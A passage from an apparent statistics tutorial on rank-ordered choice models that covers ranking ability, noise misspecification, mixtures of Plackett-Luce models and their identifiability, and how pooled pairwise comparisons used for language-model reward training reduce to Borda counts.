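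The 2017 results are harder to believe. An ownership effect of 4.02 means that owning a platform multiplies its odds by 56. Some increase over the top-choice estimate makes sense if a third of first places were guesses, but the 95 percent interval for the multiplier runs from about 6 to more than 500. The 2 percent who could rank everything also understates how much people could rank. Someone who can rank four of the six platforms is missing only the order of the last two, so about a third of the sample could rank nearly everything, compared with 43 percent in 2007.

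### Predicting who can rank

If some people really can rank more platforms than others, something about them should predict it. Milanović expected heavy players to know more platforms, so he let the chance of belonging to each class depend on weekly hours of play. The data from the 2007 students seemed to support this. In the fitted model, a student who never plays has a 31 percent chance of being unable to rank any platforms and a 25 percent chance of being able to rank them all. For a student who plays ten hours a week, the chances are about 7 and 64 percent.

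She then assigned each student to their most likely class, which put 31 percent in the class that could rank nothing and 69 percent in the class that could rank everything. The first group played an average of 0.04 hours a week and the second 5.6. That difference is not evidence for the model, because the assignment depended only on hours of play. A student's most likely class also had an average probability of just 0.44, so many of the assignments were little better than guesses.

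Milanović tested the assignments by comparing each person's predicted ability with the lowest place they gave to a platform they owned. Someone who owns a PlayStation and ranks it fourth presumably knows which three platforms they like more. The two numbers matched for 17.6 percent of people in the 2007 survey and 10.7 percent in the 2017 survey.

These hit rates are low, but they depend on a poor measure of how many platforms a student could rank. A student who owns only a PC and ranks it first has a lowest place of one, even if they could rank all six platforms. A student who owns any platform has a lowest place of at least one, so a prediction that they can rank nothing can never count as a hit. The model made that prediction for 28 students, and three quarters of them owned a PC, so at least 21 of the 91 students could not have counted as hits, whatever their true ability. The hit rates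 are therefore weak evidence about whether the model found the right people. Asking respondents which platforms they had used would have given a better test.

In the 2017 survey, the groups' hours of play did not follow the pattern Milanović expected. People whom the model assigned an ability of four played an average of 3.8 hours a week, compared with 7.0 hours for those assigned an ability of one.

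### Unstable coefficients without any guessing

Coefficients can also shrink even when everyone ranks perfectly. Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, attribute this to the assumed distribution of the noise. The ranking formula is valid for extreme value noise but not for most other distributions.

In their example, options A, B and C have systematic utilities of 2.22, 1.11 and 0, and the noise is normal with the same variance as the extreme value distribution. Everyone compares the three totals and reports the true order. The six orders then have these probabilities:

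| A, B, C | A, C, B | B, A, C | B, C, A | C, A, B | C, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48.3% | 20.3% | 20.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 2.3% |

B comes first 3.7 times as often as C, but among people who put A first, B beats C for second place by only 2.4 to 1. To come first, B or C usually needs an unusually high draw to beat A. Such draws are rare under a normal distribution, and C needs a higher one than B, so C rarely comes first. When A is first, B and C can both have ordinary draws, and C beats B more often. An analyst who assumes extreme value noise would think that people had chosen less carefully for second place. The analyst's estimated utilities for A and B would be 2.33 and 1.30 from top choices, but 1.97 and 0.95 from full rankings.

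The latent-class model is wrong in the same way. By a rough calculation, fitting it to these six probabilities assigns an ability of one to about a quarter of people, although nobody in the example guesses.

Yan and Yoo also generated 10,000 samples for each of several designs, all with respondents who never guess. With normal noise in the three-option example, the test for equal coefficients across places rejected equality in 20 percent of samples of 100 people and 78 percent of samples of 500. A sound test at the 5 percent level should reject equality in 5 percent of samples, as this one did when the noise was extreme value. With five options, normal noise and 500 people, the Hausman and Ruud multipliers fell from 0.82 at second place to 0.71 at third and 0.63 at fourth, as they would if people were losing concentration. In a design based on a real survey about electricity suppliers, with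 1,195 rankings of four options, the test rejected equality in 99 percent of samples.

Nair, Bhat and colleagues, who study transport surveys, reach a similar conclusion. They argue that the coefficients may shrink because the logit is misspecified, rather than because ranking takes mental effort. They also argue that a rank-ordered probit makes better use of the data.

The shape of the noise could explain much of the drop in the gaming data. With normal noise, the coefficients in Yan and Yoo's larger designs fell by 15 to 20 percent between top choices and full rankings. With a two-humped distribution, the largest fall was 40 percent. The ownership effect in the gaming data fell by 46 percent, from 1.78 to 0.96. A 20 percent drop would have taken it to 1.42. The full-ranking estimate is 0.46 below that, or 1.4 times the standard error of the gap, so with 91 students, normal noise with perfectly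 reliable answers remains a possible explanation.

### What defenders of the ability model can answer

In 2020, Fok and Paap, two of the economists who developed the ability model, published a newer model with Castelein. It allows for differences in taste, so a student with unusual preferences is less likely to be classed as careless. It also lets consistency vary by degrees, whereas the 2012 model allows only preference or pure chance. A person can fill the top and bottom places carefully and the middle ones at random. On a Dutch survey of political preferences, the model fit much better when changes in consistency could differ between people. This does not fully answer Yan and Yoo, because the model still assumes that the noise follows the extreme value distribution. If that assumption is wrong, some of the better fit may come from flexible consistency making up for it.

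Huls and colleagues have a better argument from their obesity experiment. They assigned the question formats at random, so the noise in people's utilities should have been similar in all groups. Yet consistency fell far more between first and second answers in the group that picked the best and then the worst than in the group that ranked. Yan and Yoo found that assuming the wrong shape for the noise does less damage when people answer more consistently, but here the larger drop came in the group whose first answers were more consistent. The shape of the noise is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, and the way people answered probably mattered too.

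Last places offer another check. Normal noise is symmetric, so in Yan and Yoo's example the last places alone imply the same utility gap between A and C, 2.33, as the first places do. Extreme value noise would make last places even more informative. But if many people guess near the bottom, last places should have little relation to ownership or hours. A close relation would therefore be strong evidence against guessing. A weak one would not prove that people guessed, because noise with a long left tail would have a similar effect.

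The cleanest solution would be to estimate preferences without assuming a shape for the noise, because if the coefficients still shrank with each added place, the shape could not be the reason. Hausman and Ruud tried an early method of this kind for continuous covariates, and Yan and Yoo report that it gave some evidence of stable estimates. *Semiparametric estimation of the random utility model with rank-ordered choice data* (Yan and Yoo, 2019) develops a more general estimator, which also allows tastes to vary when the rankings are full. The errors in its basic version shrink with the cube root of the sample size, so halving them takes eight times as many respondents instead of the usual four.

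### How many places to use

An analyst can choose the number of places before settling why the lower ones behave differently:

1. Fit the model to the top choices, then to the top two places, the top three and so on, using the same respondents each time.
2. At each step, compare the coefficients that matter for the question with those from the top choices, using the standard error of the gap as above.
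3. Stop before the first place that moves any of them by more than two standard errors, or by enough to change the practical conclusion.

The second condition in step 3 matters most in small surveys. In the gaming data, the ownership effect could fall from 1.78 to about 1.1 without failing the two-standard-error test, which would reduce the odds multiplier from 5.9 to 3.0. If very few people rank an option first, as with the GameBoy, its top-choice baseline is too imprecise for a useful comparison, so the analyst has to judge by the other coefficients.

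Using only the top ranks is also safer when everyone ranked perfectly but the model assumes the wrong shape for the noise. With one free baseline per option and no covariates, a model fitted to top choices reproduces the share of people who put each option first, whatever the shape of the noise. In Yan and Yoo's example, 6.7 percent of people rank option C first, but the model fitted to full rankings predicts 9.3 percent.

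A fixed cut-off wastes information when only a few people have trouble ranking all the options. Vijfvinkel gives the example of a survey in which 1 percent of respondents can rank only two of six items and the rest can rank them all. Cutting every ranking after second place would discard the third to sixth places that the other 99 percent could rank. With several hundred respondents, it is worth also fitting the latent-class model and checking whether it agrees with the shortened rankings. Neither approach works if many people guess their favourite, so the questionnaire should ask which options they know.

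Milanović published only two kinds of estimate for the 2007 students, one from their top choices and one from their full rankings. The two differ too much to justify using all six places, so the top-choice figure of 1.78 is the better estimate of the ownership effect, with a 95 percent interval from about 1.0 to 2.5.

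## Modelling differences in taste

The models so far give the same systematic utilities to any two students with the same age, weekly hours and platforms. The rankings of the PC are hard to explain on that basis. The PC has almost the same average rank as the Xbox, but far more first places (39 against 18) and last places (11 against 2). The measured covariates might still account for this wider spread. There might also be groups of students whose tastes differ in ways the survey did not measure, or some answers might be random.

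Platform ownership, hours played and age seem to account for about half of the PC's last places. In the model with these covariates, a 20-year-old who owns only a PC has an 8 percent chance of ranking it last if they never play, and just over 1 percent if they play four hours a week. The chance is 30 percent for a 20-year-old who owns no platform and never plays. According to Milanović's figures, nearly 30 students hardly played, and about a quarter of those did not own a PC. By a rough calculation from these figures, the model predicts about five last places for the PC.

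Pure guessing poorly explains why 11 students put the PC last. A student who orders all six platforms at random has a one in six chance of putting any given platform last, so it would take 66 such students to put the PC last 11 times on average. They would also have put the Xbox last about 11 times. Vijfvinkel fitted the ability model and estimated that 23 percent of students guessed every place and 19 percent guessed every place after the first. Even those shares imply about six last places for the Xbox.

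It is harder to rule out that students copied the order in which the questionnaire listed the platforms. The data file lists the Xbox first and the PC last, and the average ranks of the five platforms other than the PC rise in exactly the file's order. If the questionnaire used the same order, students who copied it would have put the Xbox first and the PC last. But the average ranks may also match the file because whoever wrote the list started with the popular consoles. The data are public, so anyone can check how many students gave exactly the file's order.

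If the rest is a difference in taste, it could take more than one form. Suppose, for simplicity, that students like the other five platforms equally. The table compares the PC's actual places with those predicted by three models. In the first, the PC has 3.8 times the worth of each other platform for every student. In the second, the PC's utility relative to the others is normally distributed across students, with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1.6. In the third, the PC has seven times the worth of each other platform for 70 percent of students and 0.45 times for the other 30 percent.

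| Place of the PC | Students | Same worth for all | Normal spread | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 39 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| 2nd | 13 | 25 | 17 | 19 |
| 3rd | 11 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| 4th | 10 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 5th | 6 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 6th | 11 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

Letting tastes vary between students removes most of the misfit. A normal distribution of tastes fits slightly better than two groups, but 90 students are too few to show whether tastes vary continuously or fall into two groups. Each possibility has a standard model.

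### Coefficients drawn from a distribution

The mixed rank-ordered logit gives each person their own coefficients β, drawn from a distribution f that describes the population. The probability of a ranking r is the rank-ordered logit probability averaged over that distribution:

P(r) = ∫ [∏ⱼ exp(V(rⱼ; β)) / Σₗ exp(V(l; β))] f(β | θ) dβ

The product runs over the first J − 1 places and the sum over the options still available for place j. If f is normal, θ contains the means and standard deviations of the coefficients, which the analyst estimates. If all the standard deviations are zero, the model is the ordinary rank-ordered logit. Vijfvinkel takes the random-coefficient model from a 2001 study by Calfee, Winston and Stempski on the value of car travel time.

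The product is inside the integral because a person keeps the same β for the whole ranking. Suppose students differ in how much they like Sony machines. A student who ranks the PlayStation first probably likes Sony machines more than average, so the PSP is more likely to come second. The ordinary logit leaves out this connection because it assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The integral has no simple formula, so analysts approximate it by simulation:

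1. Draw R values of β from the current guess at the distribution.
2. For each person, compute the probability of their ranking under each draw, and average the R results.
3. Add up the logarithms of these averages over all the people.
4. Change θ to raise the total, and repeat until it stops rising.

Evenly spaced draws work better than random ones. Halton sequences repeatedly subdivide the interval from 0 to 1: 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and so on. The first three points correspond to 0, −0.67 and 0.67 standard deviations of a normal distribution. In the example with a normal spread, these draws give the PC utilities of 1.2, 0.12 and 2.28. The average probability of ranking it first is 41 percent, close to the correct 43, but the probability of ranking it last averages 5 percent instead of 12, because none of the three draws represents someone who strongly dislikes the PC. Too few draws also bias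 the estimates, since the logarithm of a noisy average is too low on average. Vijfvinkel used 500 Halton draws.

The analyst has to decide which coefficients vary and what distribution they follow. Vijfvinkel let the effect of ownership vary in the gaming data and estimated a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.75. Taken literally, these estimates mean that owning a platform makes about 10 percent of students like it less. A distribution limited to positive values would rule that out. But the standard deviation has a standard error of 0.74, so the data are compatible with both no variation and a great deal of it. Since 88 percent of students owned a PC, a varying ownership effect lets the PC's utility vary, but it imposes the same variation on every other platform a student owns. Letting the PC's baseline vary would match the tally more directly.

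### Groups with their own worths

A mixture of Plackett-Luce models assumes a small number of groups, each with its own worths. If a share πg of people belongs to group g, with worths wg, the probability of a ranking is

P(r) = Σg πg P(r | wg)

where P(r | wg) is the usual Plackett-Luce probability. The analyst doesn't know who belongs to which group. If we knew the groups, we could fit each one separately, and if we knew the worths, we could work out each person's likely group. Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between the two.

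Suppose one group has worths of 6, 3 and 1 for the options A, B and C, the other has 1, 3 and 6, and our current guess is that they are equally large. Someone ranks A, B, C. The probability of that order is 0.6 × 3/4 = 0.45 in the group that likes A and 0.1 × 3/9 = 0.033 in the group that likes C. By Bayes' rule, the person belongs to the group that likes A with probability

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.033) = 0.93

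This is the expectation step. In the maximisation step, the person's ranking counts as 0.93 of a ranking when we re-estimate the worths of the group that likes A, and as 0.07 of a ranking for the other group. Each group's new share is the average of everyone's probabilities of belonging to it. If the worths are already correct and the group that likes A really contains 70 percent of people, its estimated share rises from 50 percent to 61 percent after one round and 66 percent after two.

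Each person's group probabilities are more useful than a single group assignment. In this example, assigning each person to their more likely group would be wrong for 14 percent of people, even if the worths and shares were known exactly.

Each round of EM raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the likelihood of a mixture can have several peaks, and EM may stop at a low one. If all the groups start with the same worths, every person gets the same probabilities and the groups never separate. Analysts usually run EM from many random starting points and keep the best result. In *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, Nguyen and Zhang (2023) propose a better starting point. They turn each ranking into a list of pairwise results, cluster the lists, and estimate rough utilities from the share of wins in each cluster.

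The maximisation step can also be slow. Gormley and Murphy's 2008 version uses Hunter's MM algorithm, which in Nguyen and Zhang's experiments converges slowly even for a moderate number of options. Other researchers have replaced the likelihood with a function that is easier to maximise, but this can give different estimates. Nguyen and Zhang instead adapt a fast spectral method to fractional counts, so that their algorithm still maximises the true likelihood.

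### Choosing the number of groups

Adding a group never lowers the maximum likelihood, so analysts need a penalty for complexity. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = −2ℓ + p ln n

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood, p the number of parameters and n the number of people, and lower values are better. For six platforms, a second group adds five worths and one share. With 91 students, these six parameters add 6 × ln 91 = 27 to the penalty, so the second group must raise the log-likelihood by at least 13.5 to offset it. The likelihood of a mixture can have several peaks, so poor starting points can make a useful extra group look useless.

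Covariates can help predict who belongs to which group. Gormley and Murphy developed this approach for rankings in *A mixture of experts model for rank data with applications in election studies* (2009). The share of each group becomes a function of a person's characteristics x:

πg(x) = exp(γg · x) / Σₕ exp(γₕ · x)

with γ fixed at zero for one group. Age in the rank-ordered logit changes each option's utility gradually. In this model, age changes the chance of belonging to a group whose worths are the same at every age.

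*Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) uses BIC, where lower is better, to compare models of 1,083 voters in the 1997 Irish presidential election. The best model, with a BIC of 8,491, has four groups and uses age and satisfaction with the government to predict membership. The best mixture without covariates has three groups and a BIC of 8,513. The gap of 22 is large by the usual standards, but these two models differ in both the number of groups and the use of covariates, so it does not show how much the fourth group contributed. Letting age also affect the worths within each group gives 8,512. The worst model, at 8,528, has a single group whose worths depend on satisfaction.

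### How many groups a ranking can support

The Irish voters ranked five candidates, and it is not clear that rankings of five options can reveal four groups, however many voters there are. A model is identifiable if different parameters always produce different probabilities of rankings, ignoring how the groups are labelled. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) proved that a mixture of k groups ranking m options is not identifiable if k is at least (m + 1)/2. With five options, a mixture of three or more groups is therefore not identifiable.

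Their proof includes a method for finding different mixtures that assign every ranking the same probability. Applying it to three options gives the following pair. In both mixtures, everyone likes B and C equally, and the groups differ only in A's share of the total worth.

- In world X, A has 40 percent of the worth for 70 percent of people, and 80 percent of the worth for the other 30 percent.
- In world Y, A has 20 percent of the worth for 20 percent of people, and 60 percent of the worth for the other 80 percent.

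In both worlds, 52 percent of people put A first, 29.3 percent put it second and 18.7 percent put it last. B and C are equally likely to take each remaining place, so all six orders have the same probabilities in X as in Y. Yet in X everyone likes A best, while in Y a fifth of people like it least. Even with a million respondents, an analyst cannot tell from these rankings whether a minority dislikes A.

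Comparing the number of unknowns with the number of observed proportions explains the limit. When people like all the options but one equally, the only information in a ranking is the place of that one option. With m options there are m possible places, so the data provide m − 1 independent proportions. A mixture of k such groups has k worths and k − 1 shares to estimate, or 2k − 1 unknowns. The unknowns outnumber the proportions when k is at least (m + 1)/2, which is the same condition as in the theorem.

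Mixtures this symmetrical are rare, so Zhao and colleagues also study generic identifiability, which allows exceptions that make up a negligible part of the possible parameters. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) applies the same standard to two-group mixtures of several kinds of ranking model. The table gives the 2016 paper's results.

| Options | Groups always identifiable | Identifiable with negligible exceptions | Not identifiable in every case |
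|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | | 2 or more |
| 4 or 5 | 1 or 2 | | 3 or more |
| 6 | 1 or 2 | | 4 or more |
| 8 | 1 or 2 | up to 6 | 5 or more |
| 10 | 1 or 2 | up to 24 | 6 or more |

Rankings of four or six options can therefore support two groups. The theorems don't cover three groups with six options. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that this case is identifiable, but their proof covers only two groups. They also leave open whether the exceptions are negligible for three or more groups with four, five or six options. For the gaming data, two groups are identifiable in principle, three depend on the conjecture, and four could have a rival set of groups that fits equally well. Zhao and colleagues raise this last possibility about Gormley and Murphy's analysis of an Irish election, which fitted four groups to rankings of five candidates. Their result is a reason to check for a rival set of groups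 in that election, but it doesn't show that one exists.

Identifiability also assumes unlimited data. If we add a fourth option, as well liked as B and C, to worlds X and Y and leave A's shares of the worth unchanged, the two worlds no longer give the same rankings. But the difference is small, with A coming last in 7.1 percent of rankings in X and 8.4 percent in Y. It would take about 2,300 rankings to tell the two worlds apart with 95 percent reliability, so a survey of 91 students is unlikely to do it.

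A covariate that predicts group membership can help distinguish X from Y. Suppose that in X, older people split evenly between the two groups. They then put A first 60 percent of the time and second 26 percent of the time. The groups in Y can match the 60 percent only if every older person belongs to the group that likes A best, and that group puts A second 30 percent of the time. Comparing age groups can therefore distinguish X from Y even with three options. This assumes that age changes only who belongs to each group. If age also changes the worths within the groups, the extra information may disappear. The 2016 theorems do not cover models with covariates, so they do not show whether age and satisfaction made the Irish groups identifiable.

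People do not always have to rank everything for the analyst to find two groups. According to *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019), with four or more options any of these is enough:

- everyone's top three, in order;
- top twos combined with comparisons of every pair;
- single choices from sets of two, three and four options;
- full rankings of sets of four.

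The top-three question recommended earlier for lists of six therefore still allows a search for two groups. Asking each person to rank only a set of three options can fail to identify the groups. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which half of a population firmly ranks four options A, B, C, D and the other half ranks them B, A, D, C. If each person ranks only three of the four, the answers look the same as if the halves had ranked them A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. The answers show that half the people prefer A to B and half prefer C to D, but not whether the people who prefer A to B are the same ones who prefer C to D.

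### Stable differences and noise

All these results assume that answers within each group follow the Plackett-Luce model, which fixes the form of the noise. Without that assumption and a limit on the number of groups, we can learn very little from one ranking per person about whether differences are stable. Suppose 600 people rank A, B and C, and each of the six orders occurs 100 times. Everyone may be indifferent and answering at random, or there may be six groups of 100, each committed to a different order. Both explanations give every order a probability of one sixth, so they fit equally well, and surveying more people would not distinguish them. Asking the same people again would, because indifferent people would repeat their order about one time in six, while committed people would always repeat theirs.

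Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what can be learned from comparisons of a single pair. They separate the average preference from persistent disagreement and non-binary mass. Persistent disagreement is the variance between people in their average answer, with answers coded as +1 and −1. Non-binary mass is the share of answers in which the person has no strict preference but the survey forces a choice. If each person answers once and has to choose, researchers can learn the average preference but only an upper limit on the other two quantities.

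Asking each person the same question twice identifies persistent disagreement, which equals twice the difference between how often two different people disagree and how often one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. Letting people abstain identifies the non-binary mass. The table applies both measures to the three earlier explanations of a 60 percent preference for the PlayStation over the Xbox, and adds a fourth.

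| Population | Two people disagree | One person changes answer | Persistent disagreement | Would abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% firmly prefer the PlayStation, 40% the Xbox | 48% | 0% | 0.96 | 0% |
| Everyone has the same slight preference | 48% | 48% | 0 | 0% |
| A fifth prefer the PlayStation, the rest guess | 48% | 40% | 0.16 | 80% |
| Half choose the PlayStation 80% of the time, half 40% | 48% | 40% | 0.16 | 0% |

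Single forced choices look the same in all four populations. Repeated answers distinguish the firm split and the shared preference from the other two, but an abstain option is needed to distinguish people who guess from people with moderate differences in taste.

If 100 people answer the pair twice, the standard error of persistent disagreement is about 0.1, which is small enough to detect a firm split but too large to distinguish 0.16 from zero. A full ranking covers 15 pairs of platforms, so having people rank the same list twice would give an estimate for each pair, although answers from the same person are not independent.

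Saravanan and colleagues assume that a person's two answers to the same question are independent once stable tastes are accounted for. People who remember their first answer will repeat it, which makes their tastes look firmer than they are. The method also does not distinguish between people who consistently disagree because they value different things and people who do so because they understood the question differently. In the paper's tests, which use only simulated data, a rule based on single forced choices performed close to chance when choosing whether to average out the disagreement, cater to separate tastes or ask again. The choice became reliable only when repeated questions and abstentions were used together.

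Repeats also show how strongly each person prefers one option to another. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) ask how many repeats an analyst needs to rank options by their average utility when people differ. Suppose someone chooses the PlayStation over the Xbox 80 percent of the time, which corresponds to a utility gap of ln 4 = 1.39. One of their estimators adds up 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/W, where W is the number of times the PlayStation won, and subtracts the same kind of sum for its losses. Its estimate of the gap averages 0.60 with one answer, 1.07 with three, 1.24 with five and 1.36 with ten.

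Because the error shrinks so quickly, the number of repeats has to grow only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that matters. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better in the worst case. A simpler method, which forces each person's estimate into the allowed range and then averages, needs repeats in proportion to 1/Δ². Halving Δ therefore quadruples the repeats this method needs, but adds only a fixed number for the better methods. The results assume that utilities are bounded and that the analyst knows how noisy the answers are. The better methods' guarantees also require the number of people to grow with 1/Δ².

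### Taste mistaken for ranking ability

When respondents guess the lower places in a ranking, they add noise that a model can wrongly fit as a difference in taste. Vijfvinkel tested this by simulating rankings of four options, with 1,000 samples of 1,000 respondents for each of two cases.

In one simulation, everyone could rank all four options, but the coefficient of one covariate varied between people with a standard deviation of 1.0. The ability model assigned 40 percent of them to the class that cannot rank anything. In a smaller set of simulations, this share grew with the spread of tastes and reached about half at a standard deviation of 2.0. In the simulation described earlier, tastes were identical but 60 percent of people guessed some of the lower places. The mixed rank-ordered logit estimated a standard deviation of 0.38, with a standard error of 0.04, so an analyst would have reported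 a significant difference in taste that did not exist.

This is a bachelor's thesis, and some of its results look wrong. When only tastes differed, the mixed logit was the correct model and should have come close to the true values with 1,000 respondents. But its estimates averaged 0.13 for a baseline whose true value was 1.00, and −0.50 for another whose true value was 0.25. The errors were about as large in individual samples as on average, so chance cannot explain them. Vijfvinkel suggests that the way the data were generated caused them, but a programming error is also possible. The thesis also gives the mean of the varying coefficient as 0.75 in the text and −0.75 in the table. No title among the works listed as citing Fok and colleagues on IDEAS, an index of economics research, mentions a test of this confusion.

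An example supports the result for the ability model. Suppose 80 percent of people have worths of 6, 3 and 1 for A, B and C, the other 20 percent have 1, 3 and 6, and nobody guesses. The order C, B, A then has a probability of 11.7 percent. The ability model fits one set of worths to everyone, so it treats many of the C, B, A rankings as guesses. By a rough calculation, the best fit puts about half of the population in the class that cannot rank anything, more than twice the share whose tastes differ from the majority's.

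The opposite mistake is to treat guessing as a difference in taste. When a model assumes that everyone ranks by preference, a respondent who guesses the lower places appears to have a coefficient close to zero. If other people's answers imply a coefficient of −0.75, the model needs a spread of coefficients to fit both.

The 23 percent of gaming students whom the ability model classed as unable to rank anything may therefore include some with unusual tastes. The mixed logit estimates the spread too imprecisely to tell. A second ranking from each student would help, because people with unusual tastes are more likely than guessers to repeat their answers. In the three-option example, a member of the minority gives the same order twice 30 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for someone who guesses. Longer lists and stronger preferences would make the difference easier to see. Vijfvinkel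 suggests a simpler check, asking respondents whether they found the ranking difficult.

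## What one utility means when people disagree

Mixture models and repeated answers can separate groups with different tastes, but many analysts fit a single utility to everyone's answers. They often need one score per option, for example when a developer is training a single language model for all its users. The software returns a number for each option whether or not people agree, and the number's meaning depends on the question people answered.

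### Two orders and three results

Suppose half of a large population ranks three options in the order A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Nobody guesses, and each person would give the same order if asked again. B is everyone's second choice.

If the survey records only favourites, A and C each get half the choices and B gets none. The Plackett-Luce model can match these shares only if B has a worth of zero, which means a utility of minus infinity.

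If the survey asks about pairs instead, half the people prefer A to B, half prefer B to C and half prefer A to C. The Bradley-Terry model sets the odds of preferring one option to another equal to the ratio of their worths. The odds are even in all three pairs, so A, B and C have equal worth in the model.

Full rankings give a third answer. Swapping A and C leaves the data unchanged and the likelihood has only one maximum, so A and C must have the same worth. We set it to 1 and write w for the worth of B. Both observed orders then have the probability

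1/(2 + w) × w/(1 + w)

This is largest when the slope of its logarithm is zero, which requires

1/w = 1/(2 + w) + 1/(1 + w)

Multiplying out gives w² = 2, so w is 1.414 and B comes out best. The model predicts that 1.414/3.414, or 41 percent of people, rank B first.

| Data used | Worths of A, B, C | Predicted: B first | Predicted: B above A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top choices | 1, 0, 1 | 0% | 0% |
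| Pairs | 1, 1, 1 | 33% | 50% |
| Full rankings | 1, 1.414, 1 | 41% | 59% |
| Actual shares | | 0% | 50% |

The model for top choices fails because it assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives. It predicts that if A became unavailable, everyone would choose C over B, but the half who liked A best would choose B. The model for pairs reproduces every pair exactly, but it does so by treating people who firmly disagree as if they were all indifferent. As a result, it wrongly predicts that a third of people rank B first.

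With full rankings, the model wrongly assumes that people fill each place independently of their earlier choices. Everyone who puts A first prefers B to C, and everyone who puts C first prefers B to A, so everyone ranks B second. If the worths were equal, we would expect each person to pick B an average of 5/6 times across the first two places, but everyone picks it once. The model can fit these extra picks only by raising B's worth. All three failures come from assuming that everyone shares one set of utilities.

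The model also fits the full rankings very poorly. It gives each of the two observed orders a probability of 17.2 percent, compared with 16.7 percent for random guessing. Its two most likely orders, at 20.7 percent each, are B, A, C and B, C, A, which nobody gave.

B's lead depends on the assumption that people rank from best to worst. Reversing every ranking swaps the two halves of the population and leaves the data unchanged, so a model in which people eliminate the worst option first would put B last, by the same margin. Thurstone's model with independent normal noise gives the same result in both directions, so it gives all three options the same utility. B's lead comes from the long right tail of the extreme value distribution and is not evidence of how much people like B.

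### What pairs leave out

Now suppose all six orders of A, B and C are equally common. Half the people again prefer the first option in each pair, so the results are the same as for the population with two orders. An analyst who has only anonymous pairwise comparisons cannot tell these populations apart, however many comparisons there are and whatever model the analyst fits.

A few full rankings are enough to tell the two populations apart. If all six orders were equally common, the chance that ten people would all answer A, B, C or C, B, A would be (1/3)¹⁰, or about one in 59,000. Asking only for favourites would also work here, since B comes first for a third of the population with all six orders and for nobody in the other.

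Someone who compares all three pairs also reveals their order, but only if the dataset records which comparisons came from the same person. Many datasets of AI preferences have only one comparison per person, or no identifiers. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that comparisons of three answers are needed to identify types of annotators.

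### Where strength of preference comes from

Everyone in the two-order population has a firm preference, but the model for pairs gives all the options the same utility. It can infer the size of a gap only from how consistently the answers favour one option:

| Share preferring A to B | Fitted utility gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 100% | no finite value |

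This is a reasonable way to measure strength when one person answers the same question many times. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the Bradley-Terry model would then recover the person's utilities, apart from the arbitrary choice of zero. When analysts pool answers from many people, however, the same calculation measures how much those people agree.

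If two summaries of an article differ only by a spelling mistake, everyone prefers the correct one. The gap between their fitted utilities then grows without limit, even though hardly anyone cares much. If a question splits people evenly into two groups with strong opposing preferences, the fitted gap is zero.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, look for strength in a second signal, such as how long people take to answer. People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference, but some people are faster than others at everything. The method therefore compares times only within a group of similar answers, usually those from one annotator:

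1. Write each comparison as a winner and a loser.
2. Sort the annotator's comparisons from the fastest to the slowest.
3. Add an imaginary comparison with a strength of zero at the end of the list.
4. Fit a Plackett-Luce model to the list, using the utility gap between winner and loser as the strength of each comparison.

The things being ranked here are the comparisons themselves. For a fast answer with utility gap s₁ and a slow one with gap s₂, the probability of the list is

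e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)

If the gaps are 2 for the fast answer and 1 for the slow one, this probability is 49 percent. If the gaps are swapped, it falls to 22 percent, so the fit favours the larger gap for the faster answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both assignments would be equally likely. With only one comparison in the list, the method is the same as Bradley-Terry.

In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank needed 61 to 83 percent of the data to match the Bradley-Terry model trained on all of it. Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers from language models, and it performed poorly. The annotators also had to rate and justify their choices, which may have hidden any link between response time and strength of preference.

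Agreement between annotators was more useful than their own reports of how strong their preferences were. MultiPref has four judgments of each comparison, and ranking comparisons by how far the four agreed raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 points. Using annotators' reports of whether their preference was slight or clear raised it by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. In simulated control tasks, where the method could use the true difference in performance, policies generally improved, but many of the changes were within the margin of error.

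Using annotator agreement may have improved the reward model simply because the model relied more on answers that other annotators would also have given. The improvement therefore does not show that the method measures how much people care. When four annotators split two against two, the method records a weak preference, even if all four feel strongly.

### Why pooled comparisons follow the Borda count

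Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a single utility fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options by their Borda counts if every pair is compared equally often and each option has its own utility. An option's Borda count is the average number of other options that people rank below it.

The proof uses the condition for maximum likelihood. Let p(a, c) be the share of people who prefer a to c, and û the fitted utility. At the maximum, every option a satisfies

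Σ_c σ(û(a) − û(c)) = Σ_c p(a, c)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and the sums run over the other options. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, if it meets each other option once. The right side is its actual average number of wins, which is the Borda count. In any Bradley-Terry model, an option with a higher utility has more predicted wins. Since predicted and actual wins are equal at the maximum, the option with the higher fitted utility must also have the higher Borda count.

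The options tie in the two-order population because each has a Borda count of 1. The Plackett-Luce model for full rankings put B ahead, but the theorem does not apply to that model.

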